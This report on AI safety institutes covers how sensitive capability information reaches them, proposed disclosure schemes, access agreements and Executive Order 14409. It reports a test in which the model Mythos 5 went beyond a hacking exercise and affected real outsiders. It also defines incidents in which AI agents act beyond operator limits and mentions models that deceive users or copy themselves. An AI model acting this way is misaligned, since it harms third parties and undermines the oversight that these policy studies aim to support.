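# AI Safety Institutes as Recipients and Coordinators of Sensitive Information on AI Capabilities

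## What AI safety institutes are and what information reaches them

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI systems and advises the state on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one, usually called CAISI, has changed its name twice and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The European Commission's EU AI Office is the nearest equivalent in the European Union. It does some of the same work, but its main job is to enforce the EU AI Act.

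The institutes are best known for testing, but they also receive information that the public does not have. Companies that build the most advanced systems usually find out first what those systems can do, and some of their findings would be unsafe to publish, such as a model's ability to break into a well-defended network or the exact wording that gets it to answer requests it would normally refuse. Sensitive capability information is non-public knowledge about what an AI system can do, or how its safeguards fail, that could cause harm if it spread.

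### Frontier models, evaluations and dual use

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) takes its definition of a "frontier" model from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. The declaration applies the word chiefly to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the threshold rises whenever a company builds a better one. General-purpose models pose a security problem because they can help with hacking or weapons development even if nobody designed them to. A model good enough to repair an online shop's code can also search that code for vulnerabilities, and a model that can coach a biology student through a failed laboratory procedure can coach someone who intends harm through the same steps.

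A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do. Evaluators often run it with the safeguards reduced, because a model that refuses a task gives no evidence about whether it could have done it. In cyber security they might put the model into a practice network and record how far it gets. In biology they might set novices a laboratory task, give half of them the model, and compare the two groups. The difference between the groups is the "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what the person could manage already. Measuring it well is still an open matter: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft, issued on 24 November and open for comment until February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

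A dual-use capability is one that can be used for serious harm as well as for defence or other good ends. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step in either repairing or exploiting it. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Madhu Sehwag of the testing company Scale AI gave the life-sciences example of protein synthesis, which can yield a good material or a bad one. Scale and the American institute built a test of dual-use cases called DualChem. It has 600 realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, whereas earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered questions even when they flagged them as potentially dual-use.

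Those figures are weak evidence of uplift, because they are Scale's own and answering a test question correctly is far from making a substance. They are still relevant to what a government can ask for. If the same answer helps a pharmacist and a poisoner, a company can't simply hand over a list of its model's harmful abilities. Somebody has to judge how much an ability adds, for whom, and against what defences.

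### What kinds of information there are

Capability information comes in several forms, and they do not all start in the same hands.

| Kind of information | Who usually has it first | What a leak could do |
|---|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | The developer, or an institute that ran its own test | Point attackers to the model worth getting and the task worth trying; give rivals commercial intelligence |
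| Access to the model itself, through a login or a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The developer | Put the whole ability into other hands, perhaps with the safeguards off |
| Elicitation methods: prompts, tools or extra training that bring out an ability which ordinary use does not show | The developer's testers, institutes, outside researchers | Let people draw the same ability out of models they can already use |
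| Weaknesses in safeguards, such as "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse | Often outside researchers or ordinary users | Open the model to misuse until the developer closes the gap |
| Flaws that a model has found in other people's software | Whoever ran the model | Let attackers in before the software's maintainer has a repair ready |
| Incidents in which a model or agent caused harm or escaped its limits | The staff monitoring it, or the outsider whose system it reached | Show others where the controls failed; damage the company's name, which is also a reason for it to keep quiet |
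| Data on how far AI automates the developer's own research | The developer alone | Give rivals and foreign states a measure of the company's pace, and some of its methods |

These kinds of information stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A software flaw is of little use to an attacker once the maintainer has released a fix and users have installed it. Test results become less sensitive as comparable models become common. A stolen copy of the weights stays dangerous for as long as the model's abilities do, because nobody can recall it. If an institute applied the same protection and deadline to all three, it would either respond too slowly to flaws or protect weights too weakly.

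Access has its own row because institutes use it to produce much of the other information. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that the outside access a paying customer gets may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. They distinguished black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, in which the tester can also inspect the model's internals. They also distinguished access before a model's final tuning from access afterwards. A model learns much of its habit of refusing requests during that tuning. Deeper access allows a better test, but it also means that a tester's mistake or a break-in at the institute would do the developer far more harm.

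Institutes also hold secrets of their own. Scale kept the DualChem questions out of circulation because, as its policy head Max Fenkell told FedScoop, models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. They learn the questions, and the score stops measuring the ability. A leaked test can therefore lead an institute to trust an invalid result.

American agencies have only recently agreed on terms for AI incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agent might, for example, break into another company's system, move money or operate machinery without permission. The definition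 excludes events in which an attacker planted the instruction, for example in a web page that the agent read. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. "Notify Government" is one of the document's ten voluntary practices. The arrangements around it are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants that May, lists the sharing of incident information and the division of responsibilities among the subjects for future work.

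The last row of the table is the hardest for an outsider to check. An institute can test whether a model is able to do research tasks, but the evidence of how much of a company's research the model actually does is in the company's own logs. That work is internal deployment, meaning use inside the company before release or without any release. Its extent matters to everyone else because faster research inside the company leaves less time between one dangerous capability and the next.

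### From Bletchley to "super intelligence"

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. They find that all three are government bodies with technical specialists at their core, and that they concentrate on the safety of advanced systems and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. None of the three had regulatory powers in 2024. Evaluations were central to their plans, but by that autumn only Britain had published substantial work on them. The American institute had about a dozen staff and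 $10 million at that time.

According to the paper, being part of government probably helped the institutes get information. Companies that refused access to their models may have risked stronger enforcement later, and other agencies may have shared sensitive material with an institute that they would not have shown to a private laboratory. The second point is an inference, with no documented case to support it.

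In February 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In June, as NIST (2025) told its advisers, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directed all federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some still don't. By 12 October the US centre had a new name, which appears in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) and on the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.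 The timing suggests that the order prompted the change. Both names are still in use, and NIST's list of news keeps "CAISI" for evaluations and agreements from before the autumn. CAISI remains the more convenient name because most of the centre's record dates from that period.

The focus on safety has shifted more than any other trait the 2024 study described. According to the task list on NIST's page, CAISI is industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its tasks include looking at "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", comparing American systems with those of adversaries, searching foreign models for hidden back doors, and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Loss of control over AI agents is not on the list, but the October guidance on control incidents shows that the centre is working on it.

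The gap in size between the two institutes has also grown. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and what it describes as priority access to top models. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, reported that CAISI still gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. It also reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that it no longer published its research. The last point is consistent with the disappearance of its assessments of particular AI systems, which Congress began to ask about in August, but the centre has continued to publish guidance, with the incident practices in October and the uplift draft in November.

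### Why a government body should receive the information, and whether it can use it

The argument for sharing information about AI capabilities with a government body starts from the fact that developers learn about those capabilities first. They train a model, test it and often use it for their own work before anyone outside has seen it. The people who could limit the damage from a dangerous capability, such as cyber agencies, health authorities and maintainers of widely used software, work outside the developer and need time to prepare.

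How much time defenders have depends on how soon others catch up. The AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, with the leading companies' closed models. On cyber tasks, two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The comparison covers only two models and one field, but a defender who first hears of a cyber capability when a closed model is released may have less than half a year before people can download something comparable. A warning before release gives the defender more time.

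Publishing everything at once would inform attackers and defenders at the same time. Software security has long handled this problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maintainer privately first. A company could in principle do the same with an AI capability by contacting the cyber agency directly. That works less well when nobody knows yet whom the capability threatens, or when the agency has no one who can interpret an evaluation. An institute that hears from several companies can also notice that they have all reached the same capability within weeks of each other, which no single company could see on its own.

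Secrecy is another reason for the recipient to be inside government. Variengien and Martinet note that some national security evaluations may be open only to government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information. Checking whether a model's advice on a weapon is right requires knowing the right answer, which may be classified. This doesn't settle which government body should be the recipient. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations and has it coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, so the most sensitive tests may need people outside the centre.

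The main doubt about giving these institutes sensitive information is that they may be unable to act on it. CAISI's task list covers guidelines, voluntary agreements, evaluations and coordination, but gives it no power to delay a release or order a repair. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Some dangers also have no quick remedy, whoever is in charge. A software maintainer can often fix a program in days, but a health authority that learns of a new biological capability may need years to get a vaccine.

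An institute without regulatory powers can still pass a warning to a body that has them, but this helps only if such a body exists and will listen. Araujo and colleagues even consider the lack of powers an advantage, because it kept the institutes small and quick and spared them political fights. Their argument is plausible for the early years, when the institutes mainly needed to hire good people and get access to models. It is weaker once testing reveals a problem that requires action within weeks. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can request information from developers and impose sanctions. It therefore depends less on their goodwill, but a company that volunteers its worst finding may be giving the office evidence to fine it.

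## A design for reporting dangerous capabilities

In mid-2024, no US government office was responsible for collecting warnings about dangerous AI capabilities and passing them to the agencies that could respond. The fullest published plan for such an office is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, issued that June after interviews with 66 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The plan covers only American companies, law and agencies. It borrows its basic idea from software security, where people who find something dangerous have long had to decide whom to tell first.

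### The model in software security

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used web browser. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she reports it privately to the browser's maker, the maker writes a fix and sends it to users, and the details become public only afterwards. Publication still matters because users who don't know about a flaw have less reason to install the fix. If several products share the flaw, or the maker doesn't answer, an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can take the report and find the right people.

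IAPS applies the three roles to AI. A finder is whoever first observes a dangerous capability. A coordinator receives reports, sorts them and passes them on. A defender is anyone who can reduce the harm, such as another AI developer or a company that makes DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much lead time as possible to prepare before the capability is widely available.

A dangerous capability is harder to remove than a software flaw. A developer can fix a browser flaw by changing particular lines of code, but usually can't remove a model's ability to break into computers without also removing its ability to write and understand programs. The developer can limit who uses the model, train it to refuse certain requests or withhold it, but none of that stops another company from building a model with the same ability. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous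 at hacking for public release. By the time Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino reviewed the case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar skills. In *After Mythos*, they put Chinese developers seven to eight months behind the American frontier.

Most of the repair work therefore happens outside the model, in a hospital's software or in the checks that a DNA company runs on its orders. This work also has no clear end. A browser maker can publish the details of a flaw once the fix is out, but the IAPS design sets no equivalent point for a capability. Secrecy helps only while attackers don't know that the capability exists or can't obtain a model that has it. If the model might escape its operators' control, secrecy also helps only while the developer's own security holds.

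### Four gaps

The interviews pointed to four gaps in the American arrangements of 2024, in evaluation, reporting, coordination and defence. On evaluation, several interviewees doubted that existing tests would catch the risks that worried them most, and a test built for one company's model often didn't work on another's. There was also no agreement on which abilities were dangerous enough to count. The design does little to address this gap. It assumes that usable tests exist and will improve, and calls for Congress to fund the American institute to build up testing across government.

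The reporting gap existed because those who found dangerous capabilities had many reasons to keep quiet. A company could fear that an agency would leak its secrets or that a bad result would hurt its reputation. A researcher who got a model to work out classified nuclear information might commit an offence by receiving it. Proving that a model could design an illegal drug might require making it. Many employees had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no whistleblower protection. Anyone who still wanted to warn the government had no obvious office to write to.

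One agency did receive some reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, took in test results that developers had to submit under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. But BIS had neither the task nor the resources to sort them for the rest of government. The order also relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that officials had previously used for limited surveys of the defence industry, which made a permanent reporting duty open to legal challenge. This was the coordination gap. It widened when, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records, President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. (State and European laws have since created other duties to report.)

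Health and cyber agencies were the obvious choice to defend against biological and cyber threats, but no agency was clearly responsible for defending against a model that deceives its users or copies itself to other machines.

### From finder to defender

Under the plan, a report can come from a developer's own staff, a contracted tester such as the nonprofit METR, an independent researcher or a government institute. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) presents the plan as a short memo for Congress. It would require developers to report on any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and let everyone else report voluntarily. Officials would need the power to change that threshold, since better methods can produce the same capabilities with less computing.

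The report identifies the developer and the model and marks how sensitive the contents are. It lists every test of dual-use capabilities during training and before release, with the results, the scale of the testing and who took part. It also covers current and planned safeguards, including the developer's incident response plan, and the amount of computing used for training, the chips, the location and the duration. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods, because defenders don't need them and a thief could use them to build a rival system.

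The coordinator's staff check that the finder has classed the report correctly, so that a biological result doesn't go to cyber specialists. They judge how serious and urgent the report is, remove details that others don't need, such as the names of testers, and send it to a standing working group for that kind of threat. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100 to 1,000 reports would take 15 people and $8 million a year. The $8 million is four-fifths of CAISI's current annual budget.

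Each working group has a lead agency, tentatively the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyber attack, and the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. No agency is an obvious fit for model autonomy, so a team inside the coordinator's office handles it. The lead agency checks the finding and organises a response. It might test other models of similar size to see whether the ability is already common, ask the developer to restrict access, or warn an allied government. Threats to hundreds of lives or more go to the President and the National Security Council.

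The plan calls for reporting deadlines but does not specify how long they should be for AI. It cites two precedents from American cyber rules, which give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report and federal agencies one hour.

### A cyber case and a biological one

IAPS worked through two hypothetical cases. In the cyber case, a leading company tests a model partway through training and discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company notifies the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and takes it to the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model and prepares restrictions on its use.

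The longer response uses the same ability for defence. Agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and finance work with the company to look for weaknesses in those sectors with the model, so that operators can patch them. Policymakers also impose security requirements on American developers to make theft by an adversary harder. Over the following year, attacks on infrastructure succeed much less often. When a hostile state builds a comparable model one year after the discovery and uses it to attack American infrastructure, it achieves very little.

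Part of this happened in 2026. Anthropic found the hacking ability in its own model, held back general release and gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The next steps were much less orderly than in the scenario. On 12 June the government forced the company to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the government had acted because of a narrow way round the safeguards, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the two sides as making up the rules as they went, without a shared set of facts.

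The scenario also looks generous in giving defenders a full year, when the estimates for 2026 are closer to half that. And it relies on CISA being able to repeat a frontier evaluation quickly. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

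In the biological case, a company develops a new version of a tool that designs viruses. Each version has produced a larger share of designs that would probably work than the last, and the new one can design proteins that do the same harm as known pathogens without resembling them. DNA companies screen orders mostly by comparing them with a list of dangerous sequences, so such a design could pass screening. Academic testers discover this ability before release by adding software to the tool and training it further. They either tell the company, which may be legally required to report it, or go to the coordinator through a whistleblower channel. Forecasts suggest that many others could build a similar tool within six to twelve months.

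A Defense Department laboratory confirms the finding by experiment. The agencies then ask the company to limit the tool to users affiliated with an institution, work with DNA companies on screening that doesn't depend on resemblance to known threats, and explore using the tool to design vaccines. The scenario ends there and doesn't include a year of patching or a failed attack. Screening and vaccines may well take longer than the six to twelve months available, so an early report would only reduce the danger.

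### Who should be the coordinator

The original plan identified no obvious host for the coordinator. Under the plan, the coordinator would need technical expertise, trusted contacts with companies and agencies, impartiality and very strong information security. The plan listed reasons for four possible hosts, including the American safety institute, but left the choice open.

That same month, Kraprayoon and colleagues chose BIS over the institute. BIS already received the compulsory reports under Biden's order, knew the companies that supply computing power, and understood AI hardware from its export control work. The institute was in the same department and could supply knowledge of AI safety. These were sensible reasons in June 2024, but the most important one, the compulsory reports, no longer applied once the order was revoked seven months later. In June 2026 the Commerce Department,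 with support from BIS, used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to Horizon. A company with a worrying test result now has reason to see BIS as the agency that might take its product off the market.

The main candidates in late 2026 compare roughly as follows.

| Possible host | Technical skill | Legal powers | Trust of companies | Links to intelligence agencies |
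|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strongest on frontier models | Cannot compel a report or a remedy | Comparatively good: part of a non-regulator, with voluntary testing agreements | Works with them, but leads only on unclassified tests |
| BIS | Strong on chips and export controls, less so on model testing | Export controls; no general reporting duty since January 2025 | Probably weaker since June 2026 | Shared little with other agencies in 2024 |
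| CISA | Strong on cyber, though short of staff | Binding orders to civilian federal agencies, not to AI developers | Long practice in exchanging threat information | Works with the National Security Agency |
| Department of Energy | Classified test facilities and weapons expertise at its laboratories | Not a regulator of AI developers | Research partnerships with industry | Close ties on nuclear security |
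| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Would depend on CAISI for model testing | Directs intelligence work on foreign AI | Untested | Direct |

The last row comes from Rosen and Covino, who write for the same think tank that published the original plan. They want the White House to make the intelligence director's office the central point for AI risk information, working with CAISI. They argue that the intelligence office is the natural place to collect secret reports on what hostile groups are attempting, while CAISI is better placed to receive industry's risk reports and outside evaluations. They also want Congress to give CAISI a basis in law and at least $84 million a year.

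Others would give the institute itself the central role. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" that would lead on evaluating advanced models and coordinate the response to a crisis. The US government has instead given the leading roles to other agencies. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities serious enough to make them "covered frontier models". The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the parties that the lead agencies must consult on the framework for covered models. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models.

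The coordinator could also be outside government. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, could serve as a contact point for security agencies. Such a body could start without a new law and hire more easily than a government agency. But it would find it harder to protect national security secrets, and competitors who pool information through their own association may face antitrust problems.

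On balance, the case for having CAISI receive reports is stronger than it was in 2024. The recipient has to understand evaluations, and companies are more likely to report to a body that can't punish them. The case for making CAISI the only coordinator is weak, because its budget is too small and some reports make sense only alongside classified intelligence. The division of labour that Rosen and Covino propose addresses the need for classified intelligence, but it also gives the intelligence agencies the leading role, which OpenAI opposed for evaluations.

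### Other designs

Before the American plan, *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) suggested a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would report regularly to Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A developer would file a "training run report" on the model's capabilities and computing needs, ideally a month before training began and again a month before release, with updates in between. A policy manager and two specialists would read the reports and advise standards bodies, regulators and security officials.

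They cared more about foresight than emergency response, and wanted officials to anticipate new abilities and stop making policy in a panic after each launch. Direct access to a finished model would not be enough, because it comes late and companies run some tests that the government can't. They mentioned the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became Britain's safety institute, as one alternative home for the reporting system.

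*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who receives which information. Under its scheme, governments would receive everything reported, including details of architecture, training data and methods. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information relevant to risks and safeguards, and developers would have to contribute reports to receive any. Versions sent to competitors could omit the reporting company's name to protect its reputation. The scheme has no single coordinator. Cyber and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field, and a company could disclose a dangerous capability to some parts of government and not others.

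The disagreement with IAPS over reporting architecture and training methods comes from different aims. A regulator can learn a lot from these details about where the technology is going, but an agency trying to protect a power grid mostly needs to know what the model can do and how soon others will have the same capabilities. The narrower report is better for a warning system because it omits little that defenders need and keeps the most valuable trade secrets out of government files.

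Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants information to flow in both directions. Her proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would combine company findings with classified intelligence on who is trying to misuse AI and how. It would start with biological risks, because cybersecurity already has its own channels, and later cover other weapons of mass destruction. Companies would share capability findings, dangerous prompts and signs of suspicious activity, but not identifiable user records or proprietary information. Firewalls would keep what they share from regulators and police who might use it to punish the companies, and companies acting in good faith would get some protection from liability.

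Hersman models the new center on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines information from several agencies under rules that protect Americans' privacy. She leaves open where the new center would be housed. Her proposal builds on a June 2026 presidential memorandum that, Axios reported, gave agencies until October to create a partnership with AI companies for sharing threat intelligence.

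A two-way channel fixes a weakness in the 2024 plan. A company that finds its model can help with one step of making a pathogen may not know whether that step is what holds real attackers back, but an intelligence agency might. Few people could take part, however, because only US citizens can get clearances, the process is slow, and many AI researchers are foreign. Hersman expects a core of cleared experts, occasional briefings for others, and versions of secret reports with the most sensitive parts removed.

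### Objections to the design

Many of the experts IAPS interviewed complained independently that nobody had defined "dual-use" or "dangerous" capability precisely enough. The plan uses the wording of Biden's order, which refers to a "serious risk" to security or public health but doesn't define "serious." A careful company might therefore report everything, while one worried that findings outside the definition had no legal protection might report nothing. To address this, the plan proposes a common reporting standard with severity categories, adapted from a system for ranking software flaws. The plan acknowledges that labels alone won't solve the problem, since one official may take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

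Over-reporting has already been a problem for the CyberTipline, the American system for reports of child sexual abuse material. Companies that face penalties for missing a case have an incentive to report doubtful ones, and the staff who receive the reports then struggle to find the urgent ones. The plan would limit reports to a narrow set of capabilities, use standard forms, and give known testers an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. At 1,000 reports a year, the plan's highest estimate, each of the 15 staff would handle more than one a week. That is manageable if most reports need only sorting, but not if many need a fresh evaluation. The estimate assumes that five to ten companies test their models about once a quarter, and more frequent testing would bring in more reports.

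Several experts warned that a narrow filter could miss danger that builds up through small improvements, none of which would trigger a report by itself. Kraprayoon and colleagues accept this risk for the early years. They describe the system as a fire alarm that works best for sudden jumps in capability, and would move to continuous monitoring once there was firmer evidence of danger.

A central office could also become a single point of failure. If it is slow, short of money or under political pressure, warnings stop there. The drafters describe the coordinator as a minimum rather than the only channel. A company that knows the right person at the health department can still call directly, and many agencies share the response. This deals well with delay but poorly with political pressure. When Trump rescinded Biden's order, the compulsory channel ended in a day. Kraprayoon and colleagues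 had warned that this could happen under the next administration, so they wanted Congress to write the reporting duty into law.

Foreign intelligence services would take an interest in any office that holds every major developer's test results. The Congressional Research Service warned that under the 2026 order, sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Collecting only what the coordinator needs to sort reports, and leaving out architecture and training methods, limits the damage from a breach. But even a minimal report shows a spy which company has a model worth stealing. Spreading reports across several agencies, as Kolt and colleagues suggest, would reduce what one breach exposes, though each agency would then need strong protection.

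The design is weakest against the objection that it depends almost entirely on developers looking for dangerous capabilities and then reporting them. Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to hand over test results may lead some companies to test less thoroughly. Legal protection for honest reports reduces that temptation but doesn't remove the commercial incentive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected voluntary sharing to become insufficient as transparency grew more expensive for companies.

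In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose model is speeding up its own research tenfold. The company keeps using the model despite alarming test results because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it, and worried employees don't know whom in government to call. To give officials sources other than the company's own account, the paper suggests regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline whose operators understand AI threats, and government auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

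## Access that companies grant by agreement

To learn what AI models can do, Britain and the United States have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. Companies let an institute use a model, often before release, and the institute's staff run their own tests. The reporting schemes of 2023 and 2024 would have had developers send officials a written account instead. With pre-deployment access, the institute doesn't have to take the company's word for the results. But the company still chooses which model to supply, in what version and for how long, and an institute without legal powers can only ask for more.

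### The American agreements

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reported that it has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's announcement of the three new agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, only outlines their terms. The agreements "enable government evaluation of AI models before they are publicly available" and also cover assessment after release and other research. They allow tests in classified settings, and NIST describes them as flexible enough to respond quickly when the technology changes. The announcement mentions no minimum test period, no rule for which models a company must submit and no consequence for submitting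 none. It also doesn't list what changed when CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of leading models that companies had not yet released. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for a centre with a budget of $10 million a year. The figure appears to include tests done after release, so the number of pre-release tests may be well below 40. NIST did not say how many tests led a company to change something.

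The five companies include most of the leading American developers, but not Meta. Meta has given an outside evaluator access in another setting, joining Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the AI agents these companies use internally. The five also include no foreign developers. CAISI can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, but only after its public release.

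Companies probably sign these agreements to get help from government experts as well as to keep good relations with Washington. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who can join an evaluation and give feedback. A developer that wants to know whether its model's advice on a weapon would work can't easily hire people who know the classified answer. The agreements give it a way to reach those people through CAISI, which has no power to fine it.

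### From the agreement to the published result

Once an agreement is in place, the developer must choose which version of the model to supply. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a version shows roughly what someone could do with the model if they stole its weights or found a way around every refusal, but it gives little evidence about how well the finished product's safeguards work. To assess both, an institute needs the finished version as well, and time to test each.

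CAISI's staff then run the tests, with evaluators from other agencies when the subject requires them. The developer gets the feedback and decides how to respond. It might retrain the model, tighten a filter, restrict the model to vetted customers, or release it unchanged. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements".

Any publication of results comes last, and the announcement does not promise it. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. When a new model goes on sale, people outside government usually can't tell whether CAISI tested it, what the testers found or whether the company acted on the findings. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, but confirming that a test took place, with its dates and broad subject, would reveal very little.

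More has been published about a British test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. It followed much the same steps, though it may have come after the model's release, since the model was already available in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI received the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute gave it a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, which was their standard practice at the time.

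UK AISI ran the exercise 43 times. In nine of those runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published a report on 4 August. Anthropic then studied the model's behaviour in the transcripts of the nine runs, and on 23 October the company and the institute each published an investigation. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

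The testers were measuring the model's hacking skill when they found a problem with its conduct, which the developer might never have mentioned in a written report. The institute published a result that embarrassed both sides, and the company kept cooperating. This is some evidence that relying on voluntary access doesn't stop an institute from publishing embarrassing findings. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model had affected outsiders and the incident would have been hard to keep quiet. The case doesn't show how the institute would handle an equally awkward finding that nobody outside had noticed.

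The "priority access" that UK AISI describes doesn't specify how early a company will supply a model, whether it will supply one without safeguards, or how long the institute can keep it. In the Mythos 5 case, the developer agreed to remove safeguards and to let the institute publish, but other developers may not agree to the same terms. Access can also stop, as it did when models were withheld from Britain in September 2026.

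### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order sets up a second American channel beside CAISI's agreements, and security agencies run it. The order assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. They had 60 days, until 1 August, to build two things: a test that identifies the models in question, and a framework for getting access to them. (The administration has not published the framework.)

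The test is a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The agencies use it to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number for the threshold and doesn't mention computing power, which the IAPS plan used to set its reporting threshold. A developer knows before training starts how much computing power it will use, but it can't know whether a model will pass a capability test until someone runs the test. Because the benchmark is classified, the developer may not know what it contains. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

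The NSA's director makes the final decision on each model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and others in the War Department. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, pointed out that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. One practical reason for the choice is that the NSA knows which attacks on protected networks are actually difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so a developer handing over a model with rare hacking skills might reasonably wonder whether the agency will do more than measure them. To address that worry, the order sets conditions on the government's access, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, disclosure and "use". "Use" is probably the most important, since it leaves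 room for a rule on what the government may do with the model while it has it, though the details depend on the framework. Section 5 also states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract.

The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the definition, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who then get early access to the model too.

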